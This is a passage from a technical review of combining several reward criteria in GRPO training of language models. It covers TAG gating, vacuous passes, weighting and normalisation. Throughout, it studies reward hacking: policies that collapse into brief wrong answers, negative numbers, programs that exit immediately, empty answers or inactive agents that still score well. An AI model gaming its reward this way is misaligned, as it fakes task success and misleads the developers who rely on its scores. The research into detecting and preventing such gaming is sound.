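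The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels a criterion's weight when nothing else separates the answers in a group. Suppose that none of eight sampled answers is correct and two are brief. With an auxiliary weight of w, the mean reward is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so each brief answer has an advantage of

(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

Brevity gets the same push at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.001.

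If one of the other six answers is instead long and correct, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, its advantage is +2.62 and the brief wrong answers get −0.13. The weights therefore matter only in groups with at least one correct answer. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 6.8% of the mathematics problems correctly. At that rate, 57% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and the share is higher when some problems are much harder than others.

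Li and colleagues used their model to calculate how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before training selects the easy action. These figures apply when no answer can satisfy both goals (η = 0).

| Primary success rate ρ | Without dividing by standard deviation | GRPO, starting mostly with hard answers | GRPO, starting mostly with easy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
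| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The zero means that even a fraction of 0.001 was too large. This was true from both starting points at success rates of 0.2 or less. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for some will be unsafe for others.

The weight sweep is consistent with this. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for Qwen3-1.7B in the negative-answer setting. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and only 2–3% correct. Qwen3-4B was the exception. In the same setting, with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the auxiliary reward, it reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone, and only 4.1% of its answers were negative. The larger model may have learned to solve problems before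 negative answers could spread. Alternatively, 500 steps may have been too few for the collapse to appear, since it came late in the 30-billion-parameter run.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides independent evidence for the cancelling, using agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned 10 points for success and a much smaller reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next. Wang varied the coefficient on the prediction reward from 0.01 to 0.1, but the advantages in groups without a success stayed about the same size. In every run, the agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened and ended with a success rate of at most 1%.

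When Wang subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, success rose to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% from ordinary training without the prediction reward. Li and colleagues saw no such improvement, but they tried this version only with equal weights. An equally weighted sum favours the easy action on average, so removing the division can't help. Wang's prediction reward was tiny compared with the reward for success, and it stayed tiny without the division. Li and colleagues' calculation, in the second column of the table, implies that a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 would be safe on problems with a success rate above about 11%, but they did not test this.

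Removing the division has drawbacks. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that the division automatically adjusts the step size. In *GDPO* (2026), a study from NVIDIA, a tool-using model trained without the division never learned the required output format, so a reward small enough to be harmless may also be too small for a model to learn from.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

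Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), makes one reward the anchor and pays for the others only if the answer earns it. With anchor verdict R* and auxiliary verdicts R₁, R₂ and so on, the reward is

r = R* × (1 + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

where each λ sets how much an auxiliary reward is worth. In the experiments λ = 1, so with correctness as the anchor and brevity as the only auxiliary reward, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a brief correct one 1. Unlike the minimum rule, this still pays for a correct answer that isn't brief.

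By the second theorem, TAG makes the policy in the three-action model converge to the hard action from any starting point and for any positive λ, if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. Under TAG, a brief wrong answer gets the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive. If a group has no correct answers, all rewards are zero and the policy does not change. Under a weighted sum, the reward for brevity had its full effect in these groups. Convergence may still be slow, taking 1.2 million updates in one calculated case with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95.

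In the brevity setting, TAG gave Qwen3-4B a pass@4 of 0.581, about 5 points below correctness-only training, with answers 44% shorter. For Qwen3-1.7B, pass@4 was about 3 points lower and answers were a third shorter. In the negative-answer setting, TAG matched or almost matched correctness-only training for every model. When Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, Qwen3-4B answered 45.2% of problems correctly with TAG and 1.8% with the sum of the three rewards. The choice of λ made little difference to Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4.

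Not all of the shortening is useful. After TAG training, 38.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were brief and wrong, compared with about 7% after correctness-only training, even though such answers receive no reward. Training probably reinforced brevity on problems the model could solve, and the model then became brief on problems that needed more work too. The Llama models lost more accuracy to brevity, answering 65.7% and 62.7% correctly with TAG against 76.6% with correctness alone. The 8-billion-parameter model did barely better with TAG than with the plain sum.

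In programming, TAG kept the accuracy of correctness-only training and reduced the average running time by 14% for Qwen3-1.7B and 11% for Qwen3-4B. The share of programs that were correct and faster than a human-written reference rose from 16.4% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B but did not improve for Qwen3-1.7B.

A gated reward can also discourage correct answers. Suppose a group contains four brief correct answers, two long correct ones and two wrong ones. With λ = 1, the mean reward is 0.625, so the long correct answers, at 0.5, get a negative advantage. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the model Metis-1.6, describes this problem with a reward that takes the same three values but counts an answer as short if it is no longer than the median correct answer in its group. The report traces a decline to negative advantages on valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. To fix this, it removes the penalty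 for long correct answers but still rewards short correct ones and penalises wrong ones.

### Choosing the anchor

A developer who knows that correctness matters most can make it the anchor. If the developer doesn't know which reward to choose, TAG trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measures how far each copy has moved from the original, and picks the reward that moved its copy least. The idea is that a reward with an easy shortcut will move the model further, towards strange behaviour such as answering every problem with the same negative number.

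To measure the movement, the researchers sample answers from the trained copy and calculate the average, per token, of

log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the original)

This measure is the reverse KL divergence, which uses samples from the trained copy. The choice of samples matters because the original model almost never produces the shortcut. With Qwen3-4B and the brevity reward, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Sampling from the original model instead reversed the order, giving 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. The reverse divergence was lower for correctness in all eight tabulated combinations of model and setting, by factors of 2.8 to 23.

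Small movement shows that a behaviour was already common, not that it is important. In the three-action model, a copy that has fully learned an action has moved by −log p, where p is the action's starting probability. In the chest-pain example, half of the answers already have headings and only 2% mention an ambulance, so the movement would be 0.69 for headings and 3.9 for the ambulance. The procedure would make headings the anchor, and the model would earn credit for mentioning an ambulance only in answers with headings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal, and that TAG assumes a single primary goal. A medical checklist may have several essential criteria, and the theorems cover only two pass/fail rewards.

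### Side rewards that developers actually use

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments are artificial, and developers are unlikely to reward negative numbers or programs that exit immediately. But collapse also occurs with ordinary rewards. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model trained with an additive length penalty. When the penalty applied regardless of quality, continued training eventually removed the model's reasoning faster than the model could learn to work without it. To avoid a similar problem, *HMPO* (2026) multiplies its length bonus by correctness, so short wrong answers don't earn it.

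Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, describes a closer parallel in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reward was the sum of the overlap with the reference answer, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed requests. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The size of the fall is uncertain because Verma often scored early checkpoints on only about 36 questions per dataset.

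Verma then multiplied every reward except the answer score by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows with the overlap. This worked better. In a later comparison, the plain sum also trained without collapsing, but its results were worse. Training on the answer score alone collapsed into excessive searching, so the side rewards were useful. Verma warns that the method depends on the model getting some answers at least partly right. If almost every answer scores zero, the side rewards are almost always multiplied by zero, and the model first needs examples to imitate, partial credit or easier questions.

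## Criteria that can be met by doing nothing

The programs that exited within 3 milliseconds met their time limit because they did no work. A pass like this is vacuous, meaning that the verdict is correct but the answer does none of what the criterion's writer wanted.

An answer can pass a criterion vacuously in several ways. Every answer that recommends no drug meets the criterion "if the answer recommends a drug, it gives the dose". A refusal or a blank page satisfies "does not recommend an unsafe drug". Some criteria, such as "replies in the user's language", describe what nearly every answer does. An answer can also earn credit for a later step after failing an earlier one, for example by misreading a patient's potassium result and then concluding that low potassium did not cause the patient's cramps.

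Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, use a similar term, "Vacuous Credit", for a different problem, in which a judge credits content that is missing from the answer. In one of their cases, a criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passed it. To measure such mistakes, they took 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. A better judge would fix these errors, but it would not remove vacuous passes, because in those the judge is right that the criterion is met.

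### Vacuity in formal verification

Engineers encountered this problem with conditional criteria long before anyone trained language models on checklists. In model checking, a program checks whether every possible run of a system obeys a formal rule. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example AG(req → AF grant), which means a grant eventually follows every request. A system that never sends a request satisfies this rule vacuously, so the check passes without testing how the system handles requests. The absence of requests may itself be the fault.

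In 1997, Beer and colleagues described a way to detect such passes for a limited class of rules. The later paper extends it to CTL*, a much wider logic. The method also looks for an "interesting witness", which in this example is a run that obeys the rule and contains a request. If no run contains a request, the pass is vacuous.

Developers can do something similar with a checklist by separately counting the answers in which a criterion's condition arises. Suppose twelve of sixteen answers recommend no drug, and three of the other four give the dose. A criterion that requires the dose of any recommended drug then has a pass rate of 15/16, or 94%, but only 75% of the answers that recommended a drug gave its dose. If training stops the policy from recommending drugs, the pass rate rises to 100% although the policy has learned nothing about doses.

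### An empty answer under three scoring rules

In another invented example, a user asks how to treat a twisted ankle. The checklist has ten criteria with equal weights. Four require content: how to rest the ankle, how to reduce the swelling, how to recognise a fracture and how long recovery takes. Two apply only if the answer recommends a painkiller: it must give the dose, and it must say who should not take it. The last four prohibit recommending opioids, inventing statistics, stating a diagnosis as certain and advising the user to keep walking through severe pain.

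An empty answer breaks none of the four prohibitions but fails all four content criteria. Its score depends on how the developer treats the two conditional criteria, which don't apply to it. The table compares it with two versions of an answer that meets two content criteria and breaks no prohibitions. The first version doesn't mention a painkiller, and the second does.

| Answer | Inapplicable counts as a pass | Inapplicable counts as a failure | Inapplicable leaves the denominator |
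|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Two content points, no painkiller | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Same, painkiller, neither conditional met | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same, painkiller, one conditional met | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Same, painkiller, both conditionals met | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If inapplicable criteria count as passes, recommending a painkiller can lose points but never gain any, so the policy scores best by avoiding the subject. The empty answer ties with one that makes two useful points and recommends a painkiller without a dose. If inapplicable criteria count as failures, the policy can gain points by recommending a painkiller without risking any, which encourages it to recommend painkillers to people who don't need them.

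When inapplicable criteria are left out of the denominator, recommending a painkiller can lower a good answer's score and raise a poor one's. The recommendation raises the score only if the answer meets a larger share of the conditional criteria than of the others. The answer in the table meets 6 of the other 8 criteria, so meeting one of the two conditional criteria lowers its score from 0.75 to 0.70. For an answer that meets only 3 of the other 8, the same recommendation raises the score from 0.375 to 0.40.

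These differences affect training only when the answer determines whether the condition arises. A condition such as "if the user is pregnant" depends only on the user's message, so the criterion applies to every answer in the group or to none. The three rules then differ only by a shift or scaling that GRPO removes.

It is therefore safest to decide which criteria apply before looking at the answer. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to software repositories, records applicability separately from the outcome. A repository with nothing to release gets no packaging score, while one that declares a package that won't install fails. The benchmark also reports how many dimensions each average covers, which is useful because the remaining criteria gain weight when others drop out. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*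 (2026), for example, divides 100 points equally among the applicable criteria in each dimension. A criterion is worth 14.3 points when seven apply and would be worth 25 if only four did.

The empty ankle answer scores 0.40 even when inapplicable criteria count as failures, and all of that score comes from the prohibitions. Several systems, like HealthBench, give no credit for avoiding a fault. Under the judge instructions in *RubricHub* (2026), a concise answer neither gains nor loses points on the criterion "is overly verbose". *V-Rubrics* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, marks an avoided fault as a pass but gives points only for positive criteria. Fan and Yoon subtract the prohibitions' total weight from every score, then rescale the result.

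Under any of these rules, an empty answer scores zero if the conditional criteria also earn nothing. But subtracting the same amount from every answer does not change which answers GRPO reinforces. Before dividing by the total weight, an answer that gives one useful point and breaks two prohibitions now scores −1 and an empty one scores 0, instead of 3 and 4. An empty answer is therefore still the better choice for a policy whose attempts usually break more prohibitions than they meet content criteria.

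An empty answer would fail nearly every item on the medical checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, because they consist mostly of presence criteria. A checklist made up mostly of safety rules would instead favour an empty answer.

Rewording a prohibition to include a requirement can also stop an empty answer from passing. Ryu and colleagues instruct their judge to pass a criterion that contains both only if the answer satisfies both. An empty answer would pass "does not exceed the maximum dose" but fail "recommends a painkiller and stays within the maximum dose". However, the longer wording also penalises a good answer that recommends no painkiller.

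### Criteria that every answer passes

A criterion that every sampled answer passes raises the training score but has no effect on the advantages, so the policy learns nothing from it. A criterion that every answer fails has no effect on the advantages either.

If one answer in a group of sixteen fails the criterion and rewards are otherwise equal, that answer gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get about +0.3 each, whatever the criterion's weight. The criterion therefore still discourages relapses, but only in groups where one occurs. If the policy breaks a rule in 1% of its answers, about 85% of groups of sixteen contain no violation.

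*RuACT* (2026) measured how common such criteria are in 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs from GRPO training of Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Every sampled answer passed in 35.7% of pairs and every answer failed in 25.2%, so in about 61% of pairs the criterion had no influence on the update. The proportion was similar at every plotted checkpoint. Changing the weights can't give these criteria any influence, because it only shifts influence among criteria that some answers pass and others fail.

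When a whole checklist stops separating answers, the cause is usually that every answer meets every criterion. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that this happened as the policy improved, and that the cause was almost never a checklist that rejected every answer. *RuACT* reports a high rate of universal failure, but this does not contradict the finding because it counts individual criteria. Three quarters of its groups had some criteria that every answer passed and others that every answer failed.

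Answers that all pass a criterion can still differ in quality. *RuACT* had a separate judge score the untrained model's answers from 0 to 1 on a single criterion, without seeing the pass/fail verdicts. The scores differed in 71% of the cases where every answer had passed and in 29% of those where every answer had failed. The researchers therefore split a criterion that every answer passes into up to three narrower ones, keeping only those that some answers pass and others fail. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the narrower ones share the rest. An answer that meets two of three narrower criteria earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83 of the weight instead of all of it.

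Dividing criteria improved results modestly. Across four medical and science tests, it raised Qwen3-4B's average from 56.5% with ordinary GRPO to 57.3%, about the same as changing the weights. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 47.0% with divided criteria, 45.0% with GRPO and 45.3% with reweighting. Dividing criteria also makes the checklist longer, which gives the policy more items that can earn reward.

In *EvoRubric* (2026), a model writes new criteria during training. The method ignores criteria that don't separate the current answers and removes those that every answer satisfies. Under an additive reward, ignoring a criterion for one group of answers changes nothing, because it would have added the same amount to each answer's reward and cancelled out. But once a criterion is permanently removed, the model is no longer penalized if its later answers fail it. That may be acceptable for a criterion about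 mentioning rest, but it is riskier for one that forbids opioids.

The cancellation also depends on adding up the verdicts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead estimates an answer's quality with a statistical model of how criteria behave, and reports that under this scoring even unanimous criteria can affect the advantages.

### Credit for a step whose prerequisite failed

An answer that misreads a normal potassium result can still correctly conclude that low potassium is not the problem. A reward that simply adds up the criteria gives full credit for that conclusion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* calls cases like this "false credit", where a criterion adds or subtracts points without the condition that would justify them. Its remedy is GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), which links criteria that depend on one another.

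Before training, a language model reads each question and its checklist, but no answers, and labels the links. The examples come from its instructions.

| Link | First criterion | Dependent criterion | Credit kept if the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 60% |
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that the potassium result is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 20% |
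| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) | 0% |

For each criterion i, the judge estimates the probability pᵢ that the answer does what the criterion describes. GEAR then works through the links in order and calculates an adjusted probability,

qᵢ = pᵢ × (the product of qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ over the criteria j on which i depends)

where λⱼᵢ is the share of credit kept, 0.6, 0.2 or 0. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the total positive weight. If the judge gives 0.9 to the conclusion about potassium but only 0.1 to the reading of the result, the conclusion's adjusted probability is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

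In the pregnancy example, an answer that recommends the unsafe drug without mentioning the pregnancy fails the first criterion, so the formula multiplies the penalty by zero. The answer avoids the penalty because of an omission that makes it more dangerous. The link should depend on whether the patient in the conversation is pregnant, not on whether the answer mentions it.

The researchers trained two models with GRPO, changing only how the reward combined the verdicts. A larger judge, Qwen3-32B, then graded the policies on HealthBench and on tests of writing and Chinese legal reasoning. The table gives the average score on the three tests over three runs.

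| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Conditions written into each criterion, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Same links, all credit removed on failure | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the criteria recovered about half of GEAR's gain, so the wording was part of the problem. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.6 with randomly rearranged links, slightly below the flat sum, so reducing credit arbitrarily does not help. Removing all credit for criteria that depend on a failed prerequisite also did worse than the flat sum. The researchers attribute this to mistaken verdicts, since one wrongly failed prerequisite can erase every valid pass that depends on it.

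GEAR scored higher even though the tests measured average checklist scores, which is close to what the flat sum rewards directly. This may be because GEAR's discounts reduced the influence of errors by Qwen3-8B, the smaller judge used in training. People also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method produced them, and GEAR won 72.9% of the pairs in which they chose a winner. They judged how well the answers fitted the checklist, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

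GEAR also removes some deserved credit. By the study's automatic measure, it reduced the credit and penalties counted after a failed prerequisite by 96.5%, but kept only 27% of the value of steps whose prerequisite had passed. On 300 cases labelled by people, the figures were 88% and 65%. GEAR also can't turn credit for a step into a penalty. If calling an ambulance were a strong prerequisite for giving the antacid dose, an answer that gave only the dose would still earn a fifth of the credit for it.

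### Agents that change nothing

When an agent operates software, doing nothing still leaves a complete set of records that a program can grade. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The paper's benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. Its grader checks the final records against rules such as delivery deadlines and suppliers' minimum orders.

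Each check returns pass, fail or not applicable, and inapplicable checks leave the denominator. If c is the percentage of applicable constraints met, o the score for how close the plan is to the best one, and h the percentage of record-keeping checks passed, the reward out of 100 is

R = 0.25c if any constraint fails, and 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h otherwise

Two kinds of task needed a further rule because an agent could meet some of their criteria by doing nothing. In screening tasks, the agent must accept some customer requests and reject those that break company policy. Some criteria check that the requests that should be rejected are unconfirmed and have no invoice, which is also true if the agent never looks at them. In repair tasks, a supplier cancels or a production line fails, and the agent should fix the plan with as few changes as possible. One score measures how far the final plan is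 from the original, so an agent that leaves the plan untouched gets a distance of zero, the best possible result.

Rana and Ivanov therefore set the whole reward to zero if the agent leaves every relevant record untouched in a screening task or leaves the broken plan in place in a repair task. Without these rules, they write, both kinds of task "would reward inactivity". They then tested an agent that did nothing, and it scored zero on all 300 tasks. In the tasks without a zero rule, the untouched records therefore passed none of the applicable constraints. A developer could test a checklist the same way before training by scoring a blank answer and a polite refusal.

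The zero rule for repair tasks is stricter than the one for screening tasks. In a repair task, the agent has to remove the broken plan to avoid a zero, but in a screening task it only has to change one relevant record. A screening agent could accept one order, ignore the rest and still get credit for every bad request it never examined, though a failed constraint would keep its reward below 25. Rana and Ivanov used the benchmark to test existing models, so their results do not show whether an agent trained on this reward would learn to do that.

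## Weighting criteria by importance or by shortfall

After removing vacuous passes, a developer still has to decide how much each remaining criterion should count. In the chest-pain example, the ambulance criterion needed more than six times the weight of any other before the better answer scored higher, and someone has to choose such a weight for every prompt. The developer can weight criteria by how much they matter or by whether the policy currently fails them. These methods can give different weights, since a policy may fail trivial criteria often and vital ones only occasionally.

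### Comparing criteria in pairs

Asking a language model to weight every criterion at once works poorly. Yang and colleagues instead ask it which criterion in each pair matters more for the user's request. They ask about each pair twice, reversing the order of the criteria. If the model picks the same criterion both times, they record it as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise they record a tie.

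The records form a matrix A, and the weights w are its principal eigenvector, the positive solution of

Aw = λw

with the largest possible λ. Suppose α = 2 and the model puts the ambulance above the antacid dose and both above headings. The rows of A are then (1, 2, 2), (½, 1, 2) and (½, ½, 1), and the weights come to 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. No weights could fit these records exactly. If the ambulance counts twice as much as the dose, and the dose twice as much as headings, the ambulance should count four times as much as headings, but the matrix has it at two. The eigenvector settles on about 2.5. When the records conflict too much, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view, and the new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

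Twenty criteria require 380 questions per round, but these are needed only once per prompt. The method also limits how much more weight one criterion can get than the others. If the ambulance criterion beats each of the other nineteen and those tie with one another, it gets exactly α times the weight of each. α would have to exceed 6 to put the better chest-pain answer first.

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of paired answers with known preferences, using the same criteria and verdicts throughout. The table averages their accuracy figures over the six sets.

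| Source of the weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| Numbers assigned by a model in one go | 73.2% |
| Importance labels, as Gunjal and colleagues used | 74.5% |
| Less weight for criteria whose verdicts overlap | 74.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 75.7% |

The fourth method ignores importance, yet it achieves more than 60% of the gain from pairwise comparisons. Much of the harm from equal weights in these sets may therefore come from counting the same quality several times. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each test set, which may make their method look slightly better than it is. But on the four sets where they varied α, every value of 2 or more that they tried beat the overlap correction on average.

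They also trained three models with GRPO on ordinary chat prompts. The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers.

| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | Overlap correction | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

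Pairwise weights beat equal weights by 1.0 to 2.9 points on Arena-Hard, after correcting for style and length. Yang and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, pairwise weights scored higher for all three models, and the length correction makes padding an unlikely explanation. The result is hard to apply to medicine, where tripling the weight of critical criteria left appropriateness as low as before. Yang and colleagues also warn that a weighting model may not know enough about healthcare to judge which criteria matter.

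### A fixed budget for each category

Another way to stop a long list of minor criteria from dominating is to decide each category's share of the score in advance. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, do this in MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model from scratch. It has 129 criteria in 12 categories. Finance experts gave each category c a budget W and each criterion i a base weight b of 12, 5, 2 or 1 according to its importance. The final weight is

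wᵢ = W_c × bᵢdᵢ / (the sum of bⱼdⱼ over the applicable criteria in category c)

The discount d is normally 1. For nine criteria it is 0.35, because an agent can largely meet them by keeping what the input file already contains. For example, a category on assumptions has a budget of 7% and seven criteria. Driving all the dates from a single cell is worth 2.94% of the total score. Keeping the assumptions in one place is equally important but discounted, so it is worth 1.03%.

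With equal weights, the 36 formatting criteria would make up 28% of the score and the criterion for correct final calculations less than 1%. The budgets change these shares to 9.5% and 10.4%. If a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight goes to the others in its category, so the category's share stays the same.

On the chest-pain checklist, giving each of the five concerns a fifth of the score raises answer A from 0.50 to 0.58 and lowers answer B from 0.75 to 0.64. B no longer benefits from five separate criteria about habits, but it still scores higher. For A to match B, the ambulance concern must carry about 25% of the score, with the rest divided equally among the other four.

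Even with point budgets, an agent can make up for failures in one category with points from another. According to Poeltl and colleagues, an agent that hands back the input file unchanged would score around 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, run in the company's coding tool at its highest reasoning effort, averaged 90.1 points. But no agent in the study passed more than 16% of the tasks under a stricter standard that required every final figure to be right. The researchers did not compare their weights with equal ones, and they used the scores to test existing agents, not to train them.

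*From Structure to Validity* comes closer to testing weight budgets. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared a flat list with a hierarchy, in which scores are combined within groups first. Grouping lowered agreement with the preferred answers by 0.6 points under one judge and 1.7 under the other. Correcting a flat list for overlap lowered agreement by 1.0 point under the first judge and raised it by 0.3 under the second.

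The flat list here was already weighted by importance, which a model had scored from 1 to 5 for each criterion. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether rough importance scores beat equal weights, so it need not contradict Yang and colleagues. It does show that more elaborate schemes add little to a rough score. In the pairwise tests, too, simple labels brought more than half of the improvement.

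*From Structure to Validity* concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how the scores are combined, but its evidence for a large difference is weak. Improving the criteria by checking their meaning and trying them on sample answers raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9%, a smaller gain than Yang and colleagues got from weights. The two gains were measured on different test sets, so comparing them can't settle which matters more.

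### When the judge scores some criteria more decisively

All these weights work as intended only if meeting a criterion raises its score by the same amount for every criterion. With graded scores, that amount may vary. In the earlier example, meeting the headings criterion raised the judge's score by 0.8, while meeting the ambulance criterion raised it by only 0.2. The natural correction is to rescale each criterion's scores so that they average 0 when it is unmet and 1 when it is met.

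*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tried this with correct labels for every criterion, which a developer would not normally have, and it made the ranking of answers worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups that the reward put in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

Rescaling also enlarges the judge's random errors. The correction divides the ambulance scores by 0.2, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5, while the same error in the headings scores becomes 0.125. Rescaling therefore gives more influence to a criterion on which the judge is undecided, and to the judge's uncertainty about it. Unequal gains help whenever the better answer is the one that meets the decisively scored criteria.

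Limiting extreme scores did help. The study's method estimates typical low and high scores from the current group of answers, then clips any score outside that range. This ranked 77.2% of groups perfectly. Converting the scores to pass or fail ranked only 31.4% perfectly, largely because it produced so many ties. In training, the same clipping raised Mistral-7B's score on a writing test from 43.3 to 52.2, averaged over three runs, compared with 45.8 for unclipped scores. Using a better judge helped more than clipping did. Unclipped scores from the larger Qwen3.6-27B ranked 84.9% of groups perfectly.

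The study also tested the importance weights supplied with one of its datasets. These lowered the share of perfect rankings in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. But the study defined the right order by the number of criteria each response met, which is the order equal weights are meant to produce. Correctly ranking a response that met one vital criterion above a response that met two trivial ones would count as a mistake, so the result is poor evidence against weighting by importance.

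### Normalising each reward separately

During training, GRPO's normalisation can remove the differences in reward that weights create. *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, shows this with a group of two answers and two pass/fail rewards. If one answer passes neither criterion and the other passes one, the totals are (0, 1). The mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer passes both criteria, the totals are (0, 2). Its distance from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages don't change.

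GDPO normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then adds up the results with a weight on each. For n rewards, an answer's advantage is

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

where Aₖ is the answer's normalised score on reward k. With both weights at 1, the answer that passes both criteria now gets +0.71 twice, or +1.41, and the answer that passes one still gets +0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across all the prompts in the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

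Suppose two answers pass only the first of two equally weighted criteria and a third answer passes only the second. Separate normalisation still gives every answer an advantage of zero, because the normalised rewards for the two criteria are opposite and cancel. This contradicts the study's claim that separate normalisation also produces nonzero advantages in groups where every answer has the same total. Adding a third criterion could prevent the rewards from cancelling.

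The gains in practice were moderate. Over five runs of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for ordinary GRPO.

Ichihara and colleagues, who designed MO-GRPO, proved that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage in ordinary GRPO is σᵢ/σ, its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

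In translation experiments with three models, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's Japanese before and after training. It preferred the trained version in 69% to 89% of cases after MO-GRPO and in 36% to 66% after GRPO.

This problem is smaller for checklists because pass/fail verdicts can't vary as widely as those rewards did. If a share p of the answers passes a criterion, the standard deviation of its verdicts is √(p(1−p)), which is never more than 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation also weights the criteria, because the gap between a pass and a fail becomes 1/√(p(1−p)). That gap is 2 when half of the answers pass and 4.1 when one in sixteen does. If only one in sixteen answers mentioned an ambulance, that criterion would count about twice as much as one that half of the answers pass. But the gap is also 4.1 when fifteen of sixteen pass, so a rare failure to include headings would count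 just as heavily.

Normalisation also determines when a developer can apply importance weights. Ichihara and colleagues showed that multiplying a reward by a positive constant before normalisation does not change how MO-GRPO ranks answers, because normalising divides the constant out. GDPO therefore applies its weights after normalisation.

### Lowering the weight on length

Weights may do little, even when applied in the right place, if one goal is much easier than the other. *GDPO* tested this on competition mathematics by training DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A smaller model in the same setup earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped at first.

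The researchers then reduced the weight on length, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

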